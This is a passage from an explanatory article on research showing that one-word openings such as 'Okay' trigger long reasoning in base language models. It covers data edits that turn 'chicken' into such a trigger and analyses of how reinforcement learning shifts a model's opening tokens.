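| Olmo-3-7B | 9 | 6.7 times |
| Olmo-3-32B | 4 | 3.6 times |
| Qwen3-4B | 15 | 12 times |
| Qwen3-14B | 18 | 8.7 times |

Voting can match the cue's accuracy because the correct answer is often the most common one even when most responses are wrong. The cue needs only one response, but finding it takes a one-time search of 9,600 sampled responses for each model and prompt (20 openings × 30 problems × 16 samples).

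### The word, the blank line and the position

Olmo-3-7B's cue has two parts, and either of them gives nearly the full effect by itself:

| Opening | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No cue | 41.5% |
| Full stop and single line break | 26.2% |
| Full stop, single line break and "Okay" | 70.6% |
| Full stop and blank line | 76.6% |
| Full stop, blank line and "Okay" | 76.9% |
| "Okay" directly after the prompt | 74.9% |

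The blank line seems to work mainly by making "Okay" likely. "Okay" came next in 95% of the sampled responses that began with a full stop and blank line. Accuracy is much lower when another word follows, such as "To" (56.7%) or "Answer" (17.2%). After a single line break, the most common next words are "Answer" and "Problem", and the responses that continue with them are right 14% and 1% of the time, respectively.

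Forcing "Okay" as the first token is effective even though it is only the 542nd most probable token directly after the prompt, on average, and none of the 2,000 uncued responses began with it. Branching on the ten most probable first tokens, as Wang and Zhou did, would not have found it, and neither would GCoT-decoding, whose lowest-ranked branch starts from rank 89.

Wang and colleagues found no further benefit from longer openings. They extended the cue one token at a time with the model's most likely continuation. Accuracy stayed about the same up to "Okay, so I need to find the" and then fell as the text became specific to a problem. They also tried GEPA, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites a text after seeing which responses were right. For Olmo-3-7B, GEPA produced "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which scored 67.0% on MATH-500. For Qwen3-14B, it produced 64 tokens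 of advice on structure and checking, which scored 79.3%.

The two-token cues beat these results by 11 and 7 points, although GEPA had access to the correct answers during its search. Qwen's long instruction begins with "Alright,", so the advice after it apparently made the opening less effective. Wang and colleagues ran GEPA only once per model, and another run might have found something better.

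The cue has to come early, but it can come after the first paragraph. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the beginning of the first or second paragraph, Olmo-3-7B scored 69% to 71%. When they inserted it at the beginning of the third to sixth paragraph, the model scored 23% to 30%, below the 38% it scored without a cue in the same experiment. A likely reason is that the earlier paragraphs have already established what kind of text the model is writing, or already contain an answer.

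The model sometimes makes the early switch without a cue. In one problem, a figure skater facing north spins 2,250 degrees to the right. In one response, Olmo-3-7B repeated the answer-format instructions, started a new paragraph with "Okay", worked out that the spin is six full turns and 90 degrees, and correctly answered east. Its other three responses to this problem never included "Okay", and all three were wrong. In 125 of the 2,000 uncued responses, "Okay" first appeared at the start of the second paragraph, and 64% of those 125 were correct.

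### Models that gain little or nothing

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.5% on MATH-500 with Olmo's prompt, and 94% of its responses contained no answer that the grading program could find. Olmo's cue raised accuracy only to 2.0%. The selection method also failed, because the opening with the lowest entropy was the end-of-text token. With four worked examples in the prompt, Llama scored 18.7%, and all three openings Wang and colleagues tried with that prompt lowered the score slightly.

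A cue that helps one model can lower another's accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has had extra training on mathematical text and writes out solutions without a cue. It scored 63.3%, and the best openings added only 2 to 3 points. "Okay" after a blank line lowered accuracy by 3 points, and by 12 when the prompt contained worked examples.

Models with further training have less to gain. On MATH-500, "Okay" after a blank line changed accuracy as follows:

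| Model | No cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 92.1% | 93.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking off | 87.3% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking on | 96.8% | 96.8% |

The Qwen3 chat models have a thinking setting that makes them write a long reasoning trace before the answer. With thinking off, the cue roughly doubled the response length and recovered more than half of the difference between the two settings. The cue changed nothing with thinking on, when the model already writes a long trace.

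Wang and colleagues also started the trace with "To", which helps the Qwen base models when they are given Olmo's prompt. But it lowered accuracy by 10 points in Qwen3-4B and 7 in Qwen3-14B, and shortened the responses to about a third of their usual length.

### Starting to answer or reasoning better

Part of the cue's effect may have little to do with reasoning. Without a cue, a base model may continue the instructions, restate the problem or stop, and any opening that gets it to begin a solution will then raise its score. One uncued Olmo-3-7B response that Wang and colleagues print is four tokens long and consists only of "Answer:".

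Olmo's prompt invites this kind of failure. Nine of the 20 openings that the search proposed for Olmo-3-7B simply carry on the last sentence of the prompt, with words such as "and", "in the" or "without". The 2,000 uncued responses divide up like this:

| How the response begins | Share of responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop and blank line | 29% | 71.6% |
| Full stop and single line break | 56% | 24.8% |
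| Anything else | 15% | 45.6% |

So more than half of the responses begin in the way that most often leads to a line with only an answer or a restatement of the problem. Responses that open with "Problem" can look like reasoning. In one of them, the model repeats the task, describes an approach and lists the steps, but never carries them out.

This sort of failure can greatly affect a score. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base models the same questions in different layouts. Without a suitable layout, Llama and DeepSeek models often continued the question instead of answering it. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored between 0% and 69% on MATH-500, depending on the layout.

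Reinforcement learning also reduces failures to answer. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a prompt worded almost like Olmo's, the share of responses without a valid answer fell from 41% to 3%. In models that already write long reasoning traces, the comparable problem is running out of tokens. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separated the share of responses that finish from the accuracy of those that do. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change from reinforcement learning. Finishing more often can't explain the cue's gain, because cued responses hit the limit slightly more often than uncued ones.

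Grading can exaggerate such differences further. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) reports that on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, base models mostly state their answers in the text, so a program that checks only for boxed answers misses them. But on mathematics problems, both the base models and the trained ones box nearly every answer. Wang and colleagues' grading program also accepts more than one format, so grading probably explains little of the effect here.

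Worked examples offer a way to test the explanation, because they show the model where a solution begins and how to state the answer. Wang and colleagues put four of them before each MATH-500 problem:

| Model | Four examples, no cue | Four examples and cue |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 38.8% | 67.5% |
| Olmo-3-32B | 44.4% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 47.3% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 52.3% | 83.0% |
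| SmolLM3-3B-Base | 38.0% | 38.2% |

In four of the five models, the cue still adds 16 to 43 points. SmolLM3 fits the rival explanation better, since the examples alone double its accuracy from 19.3% and the cue then adds nothing. The fit is imperfect, though, because SmolLM3 had reached 50.6% with the cue and no examples.

Results with the "Solution:" prompt support the same conclusion. Olmo-3-7B then mostly begins with words such as "The", "We", "Let" or "First", as an ordinary solution would, but it still scores only 35.2%. Adding the cue raises the score to 73.6%. The answers in the uncued responses also vary widely, with an average entropy of 2.06 bits, which would be hard to reach if most responses lacked an answer.

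With Olmo's own prompt, both "To" and "Okay" after a blank line usually get Olmo-3-7B to work on the problem, but the solutions differ. After "To" it writes a short textbook solution, while after "Okay" it writes a long one and checks its own work. A phrase such as "let me check" appears in only 5% of responses after "To", compared with 97% after "Okay". Accuracy is 41.5% with no cue, 56.7% with "To" and 76.9% with "Okay", so "To" produces somewhat less than half of the gain from "Okay" without the long, self-checking style.

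A more direct estimate comes from a version of Olmo-3-7B that Wang and colleagues trained on a tenth of the usual mid-training data. Without a cue, 31% of its responses began with a solution. Those responses were correct 20% of the time and the others 11%, for an overall accuracy of 13.8%. With the cue, accuracy was 31.9%. If every uncued response had begun with a solution and been correct as often as those that did, accuracy would have risen to about 20%. That increase is about a third of the gain from the cue. The estimate is rough because the model may begin solutions more often on easier problems, in which case the true share would be smaller.

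## How training data turns a word into a trigger for reasoning

The mid-training data suggests a simple explanation of why "Okay" triggers reasoning in Olmo-3-7B. Ettinger and colleagues report that about 7% of the tokens come from synthetic reasoning traces, which are long solutions written by other models such as Alibaba's QwQ and Google's Gemini. Wang and colleagues checked 148,607 of these traces and found that 83% begin with "Okay". A model that learns to predict such text will learn that an answer starting with "Okay" usually continues as a long worked solution.

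In other models too, the trigger word is the one that begins their training traces. In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models an empty reasoning trace, which normally makes them answer directly, and then added a new tag and a trigger word. Qwen3-8B, which learned from traces that begin with "Okay", scored 83.2% on MATH-500 with the empty trace alone, 92.3% with "Okay" and 82.2% with "We". DASD-4B-Thinking, a smaller model from Alibaba, learned from traces that begin with "We need", and "We" raised its accuracy from 82.4% to 88.8%.

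These are only correlations. "Okay" might trigger reasoning because people write it before thinking aloud, and the training traces might begin with it for the same reason. Testing whether the traces cause the effect requires changing the data and retraining the model.

### Renaming "okay" and redirecting it

Wang and colleagues could do this with Olmo 3 because the Allen Institute for AI has published its data, its training recipe and its intermediate checkpoints. They took Olmo-3-7B as it was at the end of pretraining and put it through mid-training three times, on three versions of the same 10 billion tokens:

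- The unedited mix is the data as released.
- In the renamed mix, "chicken" replaces the word "okay" everywhere, in ordinary web pages as well as in the traces.
- The redirected mix has the same replacement and one more. In a collection of short synthetic questions and answers, "Okay," replaces the label "Question:" at the start of paragraphs.

All three runs used the same starting checkpoint, document order, training settings and random seed. They covered only a tenth of the usual mid-training, so the resulting models are weaker than the released Olmo-3-7B. The table shows their accuracy on MATH-500 with Olmo's prompt and a limit of 7,168 tokens. Each word follows a full stop and a blank line, as in the original cue.

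| Opening | Unedited | Renamed | Redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| "Hmm" | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |
| "Alright" | 30.9% | 37.8% | 40.1% |

Renaming turns "Chicken" from a harmful opening into one that works about as well as "Okay". On GSM8K, accuracy with "Chicken" rises from 2.2% to 60.6%. The model's most likely continuation changes from "Chicken McNuggets are sold in" after training on the unedited mix to "Chicken, let's see" after training on the renamed mix, and the probability of a comma after "Chicken" rises from 2% to 99%.

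The second edit makes "Okay" introduce questions, and only that word loses its effect. The edit doesn't damage the model's ability to solve problems, since the edited model scores 40.1% when the response begins with "Chicken". "Hmm" and "Alright" also keep their effect.

In the table, accuracy without a cue also rises after the edits, from 13.8% to 23.3% and then 26.7%, and accuracy with "Hmm" rises 7 points after a renaming that didn't change that word. The edited models begin more of their responses with a solution, and those solutions are right more often, but Wang and colleagues do not establish why. It could be chance, since each mix got only one training run and the reported uncertainties cover only the sampling of responses. With the "Solution:" prompt, accuracy without a cue fell after renaming, from 19.6% to 13.3%, so the renamed model isn't better with every prompt. These shifts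 are all much smaller than the 35-point gain with "Chicken".

The new trigger improved programming scores only slightly. On HumanEval, the renamed model scored 31.7% with "Chicken" and 29.4% without a cue. "Okay" hadn't helped the unedited model much either, raising its score from 27.5% to 31.6%.

### One factorisation problem in three models

One of the test problems is to factor ab + 5b + 2a + 10. The first two terms share the factor b and the last two share the factor 2, which gives b(a + 5) + 2(a + 5), and therefore (a + 5)(b + 2). Wang and colleagues print the first response from each model with each opening:

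| Training mix | Response after "Okay" | Response after "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Correct, 389 tokens | Makes up a problem about chicken nuggets in sets of 6, 9 or 12 and answers 18 |
| Renamed | Correct, 590 tokens | Correct, 373 tokens |
| Redirected | Asks for the first step in solving 2x + 3 = 5x − 4 and answers its own question, 35 tokens | Correct, 861 tokens |

Both correct "Chicken" responses begin "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression", and one later states that the two groups share the factor a + 5. After "Okay", the redirected model writes a new question and a brief answer, as in the documents where "Okay," had replaced "Question:", rather than attempting the original problem.

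So the link between the word and the behaviour is learned, and training can create it for a word that has nothing to do with mathematics. The edits don't show whether the model memorised its solutions or works them out, because they change only the word that comes before a solution. Renaming "okay" would have the same effect in either case.

"Chicken" also kept its ordinary meaning. Given "A chicken is a", the renamed model goes on to describe a bird of the order Galliformes. But given "Dinner was almost ready. Chicken", it continues with ", I'm going to go get my coat", as if the word were "Okay". The edit had replaced "okay" everywhere it was used, so the model learned to treat "chicken" as an interjection at the start of a sentence and as a bird or food elsewhere.

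### Why "Okay" survives its removal

After renaming, the mid-training data no longer contains the word "okay", yet an "Okay" opening still gives 38.3%. However, the probability that the model picks the word by itself after the full stop and blank line drops from 0.15 to about 1 in 2 million.

"Okay" probably still works because the model learned something about it in pretraining. Wang and colleagues found that the cue already raised accuracy in checkpoints from before mid-training, though by less than it does later. At that point, a comma follows "Okay" 67% of the time, and the most likely continuation is "Okay, so I'm not sure". The model probably learned this pattern from ordinary text, since Ettinger and colleagues saved collections of question-answer pairs and chats for later stages of training. However, the pretraining web pages run up to the end of 2024, so some may contain text written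 by other models.

"Hmm" is better evidence for this account than "Okay". It opens only 13 of the 148,607 traces, but in the unedited model it scores 30.4%, almost as much as "Okay". The model seems to have learned from ordinary text that "Okay", "Alright" and "Hmm" introduce the same kind of thinking aloud. Mid-training then teaches it to solve problems in that style, and what it learns after one of these words carries over to the others. Removing "okay" takes away one of the words that introduce that style, but the renamed data doesn't teach the model to do something else after "okay", whereas the redirected data does.

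A word with no suitable meaning, such as "Chicken", can become a trigger for reasoning, but a word that people already use when thinking aloud, such as "Okay", needs much less training.

### More data, other words and a second model

The 10-billion-token runs might have overstated the effect, because a word's newly learned use could fade with more training. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the renaming on all 100 billion tokens of Olmo's mid-training mix. With "Chicken" as the cue, the resulting model scored 76.9%, compared with 18.2% for the model trained on the unedited mix. With "Okay", the two models scored 75.1% and 75.4%, respectively. Without a cue, accuracy was again higher after renaming, at 58.2% compared with 46.7%. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the redirecting edit at this scale.

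They also tried the edits on another pair of words, with 10 billion tokens. "Alright" opens 6% of Olmo's traces. When they replaced it with "duck" throughout the data, accuracy with "Duck" rose from 4.6% to 35.3%. When "Alright," also replaced the label "Answer:" in a set of multiple-choice flashcards, accuracy with "Alright" fell from 37.1% to 6.5%, while accuracy with "Okay" was still 33.7%.

The second model was SmolLM3-3B. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, the model's training included reasoning datasets only in the final stage, between 10 trillion and 11.1 trillion tokens. Wang and colleagues started from the last checkpoint before that stage, so that the model would not have seen any of these reasoning traces before the edits. They trained it on 2 billion tokens of the final-stage mix, in which traces make up 0.55% of the tokens, then repeated the experiment with the share raised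 to 10%.

The renaming was narrower than in Olmo. It changed "Okay," only where it opens a trace or a paragraph within one, and left the word alone in ordinary text. Responses had a limit of 3,072 tokens, which many of them reached, so the accuracies are low:

| Opening | 0.55% traces: unedited | Renamed | Redirected | 10% traces: unedited | Renamed | Redirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 5.4% | 5.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 8.7% | 7.5% |
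| "Okay" | 19.3% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 25.1% | 25.9% | 2.4% |
| "Chicken" | 1.1% | 11.7% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 25.8% | 26.1% |

The pattern is the same as in Olmo, but accuracy without a cue hardly changes here, so renaming a cue does not always produce the rise seen in Olmo.

The strength of the new trigger depends on how many traces begin with it. With 0.55% traces in the training data, the edit put "Chicken" at the start of 1,371 traces, and the word scored 11.7%, compared with 19.0% for "Okay". With 10% traces, "Chicken" opened 25,510 traces and the two words scored the same. In another run with 10% traces, "Duck" opened 2,340 traces and scored 14.1%, compared with 24.8% for "Okay". In Olmo, "Hmm" became a trigger with only 13 traces, presumably because the model had already learned most of the association with reasoning in pretraining.

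The SmolLM3 results also show that what the model learns about a word is tied to the word's position. In its training data, a special marker comes just before each trace. In the redirected model with 10% traces, "Okay" scores 2.4% after a blank line but 25.0% after the marker, where the edit had never placed it in front of a question. The marker also has some effect of its own, since "Chicken" in the unedited model scores 11.6% after the marker and 1.4% after a blank line.

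### "Think duck duck goose"

An instruction in the prompt might work in a similar way. The phrase "Think step by step" occurs near worked solutions in the training data, so a model could learn to respond to that association, as it does with "Okay", rather than to what the phrase means.

Wang and colleagues replaced every "step by step" in the 10-billion-token mix with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, and trained Olmo-3-7B again. They then put one of two instructions in the first line of the prompt, without prefilling anything:

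| Benchmark | Instruction | Unedited mix | Edited mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | "Think step by step" | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| MATH-500 | "Think duck duck goose" | 6.4% | 16.5% |
| GSM8K | "Think step by step" | 9.5% | 16.0% |
| GSM8K | "Think duck duck goose" | 4.2% | 18.8% |

After the edit, the nonsense instruction does at least as well as the real one, but the effect is much smaller than with the openings. "Think duck duck goose" gains 10 points on MATH-500, and "Think step by step" gains almost 3 even though the phrase is no longer in the mid-training data. If those 3 points reflect a general difference between the two training runs, the new association accounts for only about 7 of the 10.

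The edit also had little effect to transfer, because the ordinary instruction beats the nonsense one by only 6 points in the unedited model. 12.2% is far below the 31.9% that the same model reaches when its response begins with "Okay". The experiment shows that a phrase can gain the effect of a weak instruction without describing what to do. It provides little evidence about stronger models that follow detailed instructions, for which the meaning of the words may matter much more.

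### Which training documents the responses resemble

The edits change a model's behaviour, and Wang and colleagues also looked for a corresponding change inside the model. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which the next layer uses. Similar kinds of text tend to produce similar hidden states, so comparing the states from a response with those from training documents can indicate what kind of text the model is writing.

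For Olmo-3-7B they built a reference collection of 48,496 hidden states from 12,738 training documents. The documents fall into eight groups of about the same size, such as reasoning traces, mathematical exposition, short questions and answers, code and web pages. They then took the hidden state at every eighth token of a response and found the ten most similar states in the collection by cosine similarity:

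cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, whatever their size. If seven of the ten nearest states come from reasoning traces, the share for that group is 70%. This share is a rough measure. When the same method was used to identify which group a training document belonged to, it was right 67% of the time, compared with roughly one in eight for random guessing.

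Even without a cue, 66% of the nearest states come from reasoning traces, so what matters is how an opening changes the shares:

| Opening | Group whose share increases | Usual response | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Okay" | Reasoning traces | A long solution with checks | 76.9% |
| "To" | Mathematical exposition | A short textbook solution | 56.7% |
| "Answer" | Short questions and answers | A single line | 17.2% |
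| "Problem" | Meta-reasoning | A restated task and a plan | 6.3% |

The meta-reasoning group consists of two synthetic sources about mathematics and code, which Ettinger and colleagues classify as reasoning data. A response that begins with "Problem" resembles these documents but almost never gets the right answer. In one example, the task is to find t(g(16)), where t(x) = 3 − g(x) and g(x) = √x. Since g(16) = 4, the answer is 3 − √4 = 1.

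After "Problem", the model only lists three steps: compute g(16), substitute the result into t(x), and simplify. After "Answer", it writes only 3 − √16, which skips one of the two square roots. After "Okay", it works out the correct answer and checks it.

The hidden states thus seem to reflect the kind of document the model is writing more than whether it is solving the problem. A plan for a solution resembles reasoning in subject and vocabulary but lacks the calculation, so similarity to reasoning text is not by itself a sign that a model is reasoning well.

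The data edits make the comparison more convincing. In the model trained on the unedited mix, 36% of the nearest hidden states after "Chicken" come from reasoning traces. In the model trained on the renamed data, 79% do, about the same as for "Okay", and accuracy is also higher. The nearest documents don't show which training data caused a response, but the edit provides causal evidence, and the hidden states change as the explanation predicts.

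They also help to explain why "Okay" works only early in a response. When Wang and colleagues inserted it at the start of the second paragraph, the share of reasoning traces was still 21 points higher 256 tokens later. At the start of the fourth paragraph, the share jumped at the word itself, but the difference was within the noise after 16 tokens. The share also falls quickly in ordinary web pages, from 79% at an "Okay" that opens a paragraph to 5% within eight tokens.

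### Models without synthetic traces

Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 were both trained on synthetic traces that pair the same few openings with reasoning thousands of times. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the effect unusually strong, and they did not test the edits on a model trained without such data. Llama-3.1-8B, for which they found no effective cue, may have been trained on fewer such pairings, but it differs from the other models in too many ways to show that the training data is the reason.

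PaLM-2's behavior is harder to explain this way. The model was released in 2023, before developers commonly trained models on long synthetic traces, yet Wang and Zhou found that some first tokens led it to produce worked solutions. It may have learned the connection from textbooks and websites, where "We can calculate" usually comes before a calculation. Google has not published the training data, so outside researchers can't edit it to test this explanation.

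## What reinforcement learning changes at the start of a response

Training data can make "Okay" a trigger for step-by-step reasoning, but a base model still has to generate the word. After Olmo's prompt, Olmo-3-7B gives its two-token cue a probability of only 0.14. Reinforcement learning could therefore raise accuracy by making a good opening more likely, which changes p(c | x), or by improving what the model writes after a given opening, which changes p(y | x, c). Wang and colleagues ran several experiments to distinguish these effects.

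### How a reward reaches the first token

They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a group of G responses to a problem, 16 in this case, and the program gives each one a reward r of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the group's average reward gives each response an advantage:

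Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1 / G) · Σⱼ rⱼ

If 4 of the 16 responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.75 and each incorrect one has an advantage of −0.25. Training uses only solutions that the model generated itself. It raises the probability of the tokens in the correct responses and lowers it for the tokens in the incorrect ones, by a limited amount per step. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

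The first token gets the same credit as every other token in the response. The invented model from earlier opens with "We" 5% of the time and is then right 70% of the time, compared with 20% when it opens with a bare number. Its average reward is 0.225, so responses that open with "We" have an average advantage of 0.475 and the others have an average advantage of −0.025. Training will make "We" more common even if the model gets no better at arithmetic.

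The cues did become more common with training. Over 300 steps on MATH problems, the probability of Olmo-3-7B's cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65, and that of "Alright," in Qwen3-14B rose from 0.04 to 0.58. In Qwen3-4B, the increase was spread across openings that start with "To". Their total probability rose from 0.20 to 0.58, while that of "To determine" rose only from 0.02 to 0.08.

### Where the two models' predictions differ

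To find out whether training had also changed the rest of the response, Wang and colleagues gave the base model and the trained model identical text and compared their predictions for the next token, one position at a time. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p_RL ‖ p_base) = Σᵥ p_RL(v) · log [ p_RL(v) / p_base(v) ]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and is 0 when the two models give identical probabilities. With only two outcomes, the cue and everything else, raising the cue's probability from 0.14 to 0.65 gives a divergence of 0.68, compared with 0.002 for raising some later token's probability from 0.88 to 0.90.

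On MATH-500, the divergence was highest at the first two positions and small after that. The pattern was the same whether the text came from the trained model or the base model.

This doesn't yet show that the opening causes the higher accuracy, because small differences later in the response can add up. A divergence of 0.002 per token totals 3 over 1,500 tokens, more than four times the 0.68 at the start.

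### Swapping the openings

A more direct test is to let one model write the opening and the other continue. Wang and colleagues did this with Olmo-3-7B on MATH-500:

| Model for the opening | Model for the continuation | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7% | 4,625 |
| Base | Trained | 43.7% | 8,380 |
| Trained | Base | 77.7% | 6,831 |
| Trained | Trained | 75.1% | 9,408 |

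The base model gains 36 points of accuracy when given the trained model's opening, which puts it 2.6 points ahead of the trained model. That lead could easily be noise, since each accuracy has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.5 points. The trained model gains only 2 points when given the base model's opening.

The opening was longer in this experiment than in the others. It included everything up to the first blank line, plus the next two tokens, which were "Okay," in 99% of the trained model's responses. Some of the trained model's openings might therefore have contained part of a solution, but this can't have mattered much, because the base model also scored 77.7% with the fixed cue.

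The 43.7% result for the base model's openings probably understates how well the trained model can recover from a bad first word. A base model often writes a line such as "Answer: 1002" before any blank line, or stops without writing a blank line at all. In those cases, the trained model took over a response that already contained an answer.

The cue alone matches reinforcement learning on MATH-500 but not on harder problems, and the difference there remains when both models get the same cue. The table compares Olmo-3-7B with the released RL-Zero version:

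| Benchmark | Base model with cue | Trained model with cue |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.9% | 75.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 59.5% | 69.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 34.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 22.7% | 28.8% |

Both columns use the same opening, so the trained model's lead of 6 to 11 points on the three competition sets must come from the continuation. Each set has only 30 or 40 problems, but the trained model is ahead on all three.

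The trained model's better openings also depend on the prompt. The RL-Zero version scores 75.0% on MATH-500 with the prompt used in its training, and the cue adds nothing. With the "Solution:" prompt it scores 52.8%, and the cue raises that to 77.5%. Wang and colleagues also trained their own version of Olmo-3-32B. Its score falls from 89.7% to 54.3% when they switch to the "Solution:" prompt, and a cue raises it to 92.4%. Much of what these models learned was evidently how to start a response after one particular prompt.

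### Forcing the cue during training

If reinforcement learning mainly teaches the opening, it should have less effect when the opening is already supplied. Wang and colleagues repeated the training, but prefilled the cue in every response and excluded it from the loss, so that only the continuation could change.

Before any reinforcement learning, Olmo-3-7B with the cue was as accurate as it was after about 100 steps of ordinary training. For Qwen3-14B, the cue was equivalent to about 50 steps. Further training with the cue improved these two models little, and the ordinary runs caught up. But Qwen3-4B kept improving with the cue, and after 100 steps it was as accurate as it was after 300 steps of ordinary training.

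These runs were short, covering the training set only about 1.3 times in 300 steps of 32 problems each. Responses were limited to 4,096 tokens, which leaves little room for the long solutions that hard problems need.

### Editing one weight matrix

Wang and colleagues also raised the cue's probability without any reinforcement learning, by changing a single weight matrix W in the last layer. The change ΔW had to make the cue more likely while disturbing ordinary text as little as possible:

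maximise ⟨G, ΔW⟩ subject to tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) ≤ ε²

G is the gradient of the cue's log-probability, so ⟨G, ΔW⟩ estimates how much the edit raises that log-probability. The matrix C describes the layer's typical inputs on ordinary text, and the constraint limits the average squared change in the layer's output on that text. The solution is proportional to G C⁻¹, which avoids the input directions most common in ordinary text.

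They computed G from ten MATH problems without using the answers, and C from 32,000 tokens of Olmo's mid-training data. They then scaled the edit until the cue had an average probability of 0.95. In both Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B, accuracy came close to the level reached by prefilling the cue, and the edited models predicted ordinary web text almost as well as before.

This result is more informative because the edit is to the last layer. That layer's output affects only the choice of the next token and isn't used directly in the calculations for later tokens. The edit can therefore make the model write "Okay" but can't improve the processing behind the solution that follows.

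Reinforcement learning changed the same matrix in a similar way. In Olmo-3-7B, two directions account for 56% of the squared size of the update, and both favour line breaks and variants of "Okay".

### A mathematical model of rare long solutions

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, analyse a simple case in which a model can solve a task but this ability doesn't appear under greedy decoding. The task is to find the parity of d bits, defined here as their product, where each bit is +1 or −1. For example, the parity of −1, +1, +1, −1, +1 is +1.

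The training text mixes short and long solutions. A short solution gives only the answer, "+1". A long solution gives the running product after each bit, "−1, −1, −1, +1, +1", and ends with the answer. A fraction p of the solutions are long.

Each step of a long solution needs only the previous product and one new bit, so a model learns the long solutions quickly. Learning to give the parity in one step is believed to take a number of examples that grows exponentially with d. After a realistic amount of training, the model therefore writes a correct long solution with probability p and otherwise guesses. With random sampling, its accuracy is

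p + (1 − p) / 2 = (1 + p) / 2

With p = 0.25, it is right 62.5% of the time, but greedy decoding does no better than a coin toss. To see why, follow the first two tokens. A long solution always starts by repeating the first bit, and a short one happens to match that bit half the time. The first bit is therefore the most probable first token, with a probability of (1 + p) / 2, or 0.625. The chance that the model then continues with a long solution is

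p / [ p + (1 − p) / 2 ] = 2p / (1 + p)

which is 0.4 for p = 0.25. Stopping has a probability of 0.6, so greedy decoding repeats the first bit and stops. It writes the long solution only if 2p / (1 + p) is above one half, which requires p to be above one third. Below that threshold, someone who looks only at the greedy response would conclude that the model can't compute parity.

The theorem covers a simple form of reinforcement learning called STaR, in which the model samples responses, keeps the correct ones and trains on those. All the long solutions are correct but only half of the short ones are, so each round doubles the odds of a long solution, changing the share of long solutions from p to 2p / (1 + p). Starting from 25%, the share rises to 40% after one round, and greedy decoding then gets every problem right. Starting from 1%, reaching that point takes six rounds.

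In general, the number of rounds grows with log((1 − p) / p). Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the number of training steps for the whole procedure is polynomial in d if long solutions are not exponentially rare. The proof applies to a chain of linear predictors rather than a transformer, and to a reward that checks every step of the solution.

Their experiments with small transformers showed the same pattern. With 50 bits and p = 0.25, greedy accuracy was still about 50% after more than ten million training sequences, and reinforcement learning then quickly raised it to 100%. Reinforcement learning could fail if it started before the model had learned to carry out the long solutions. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K with the steps removed from 95% of the solutions. Reinforcement learning soon made it as accurate as a model fine-tuned on complete solutions.

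The argument also applies to ordinary language models, where direct answers are not coin tosses and worked solutions are sometimes wrong. Keeping only the correct responses multiplies the odds of an opening by the ratio of the model's accuracy after that opening to its accuracy after the alternative. For the invented model above, the ratio is 70% to 20%, so each round multiplies the odds of "We" by 3.5. Its share rises from 5% to 16% after one round, 39% after two and 69% after three, when the greedy response begins with "We". The model's accuracy after each opening stays the same throughout.

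The result depends on the training text already containing correct long solutions to the same task. It shows that reinforcement learning can produce a sudden, large improvement without teaching a new skill, but it can't show that this is all reinforcement learning does in a large language model. In fact, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B kept rising past that of the model fine-tuned on complete solutions, and its responses no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that Llama was by then drawing on its pretraining.

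### The dispute over new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues for the second view. It compares base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, for k up to 1,024. The trained models solved more problems with few attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points after 128 attempts.

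In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on those and on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

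During reinforcement learning, pass@1 rises while pass@256 slowly falls. If training makes good openings more probable, that would explain why only pass@1 rises, because the base model will also find a good opening somewhere in 256 attempts. The fall in pass@256 suggests that training also removes some of the variety that occasionally led to a solution. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature to make its output as varied as the base model's, but this closed only part of the gap in pass@256.

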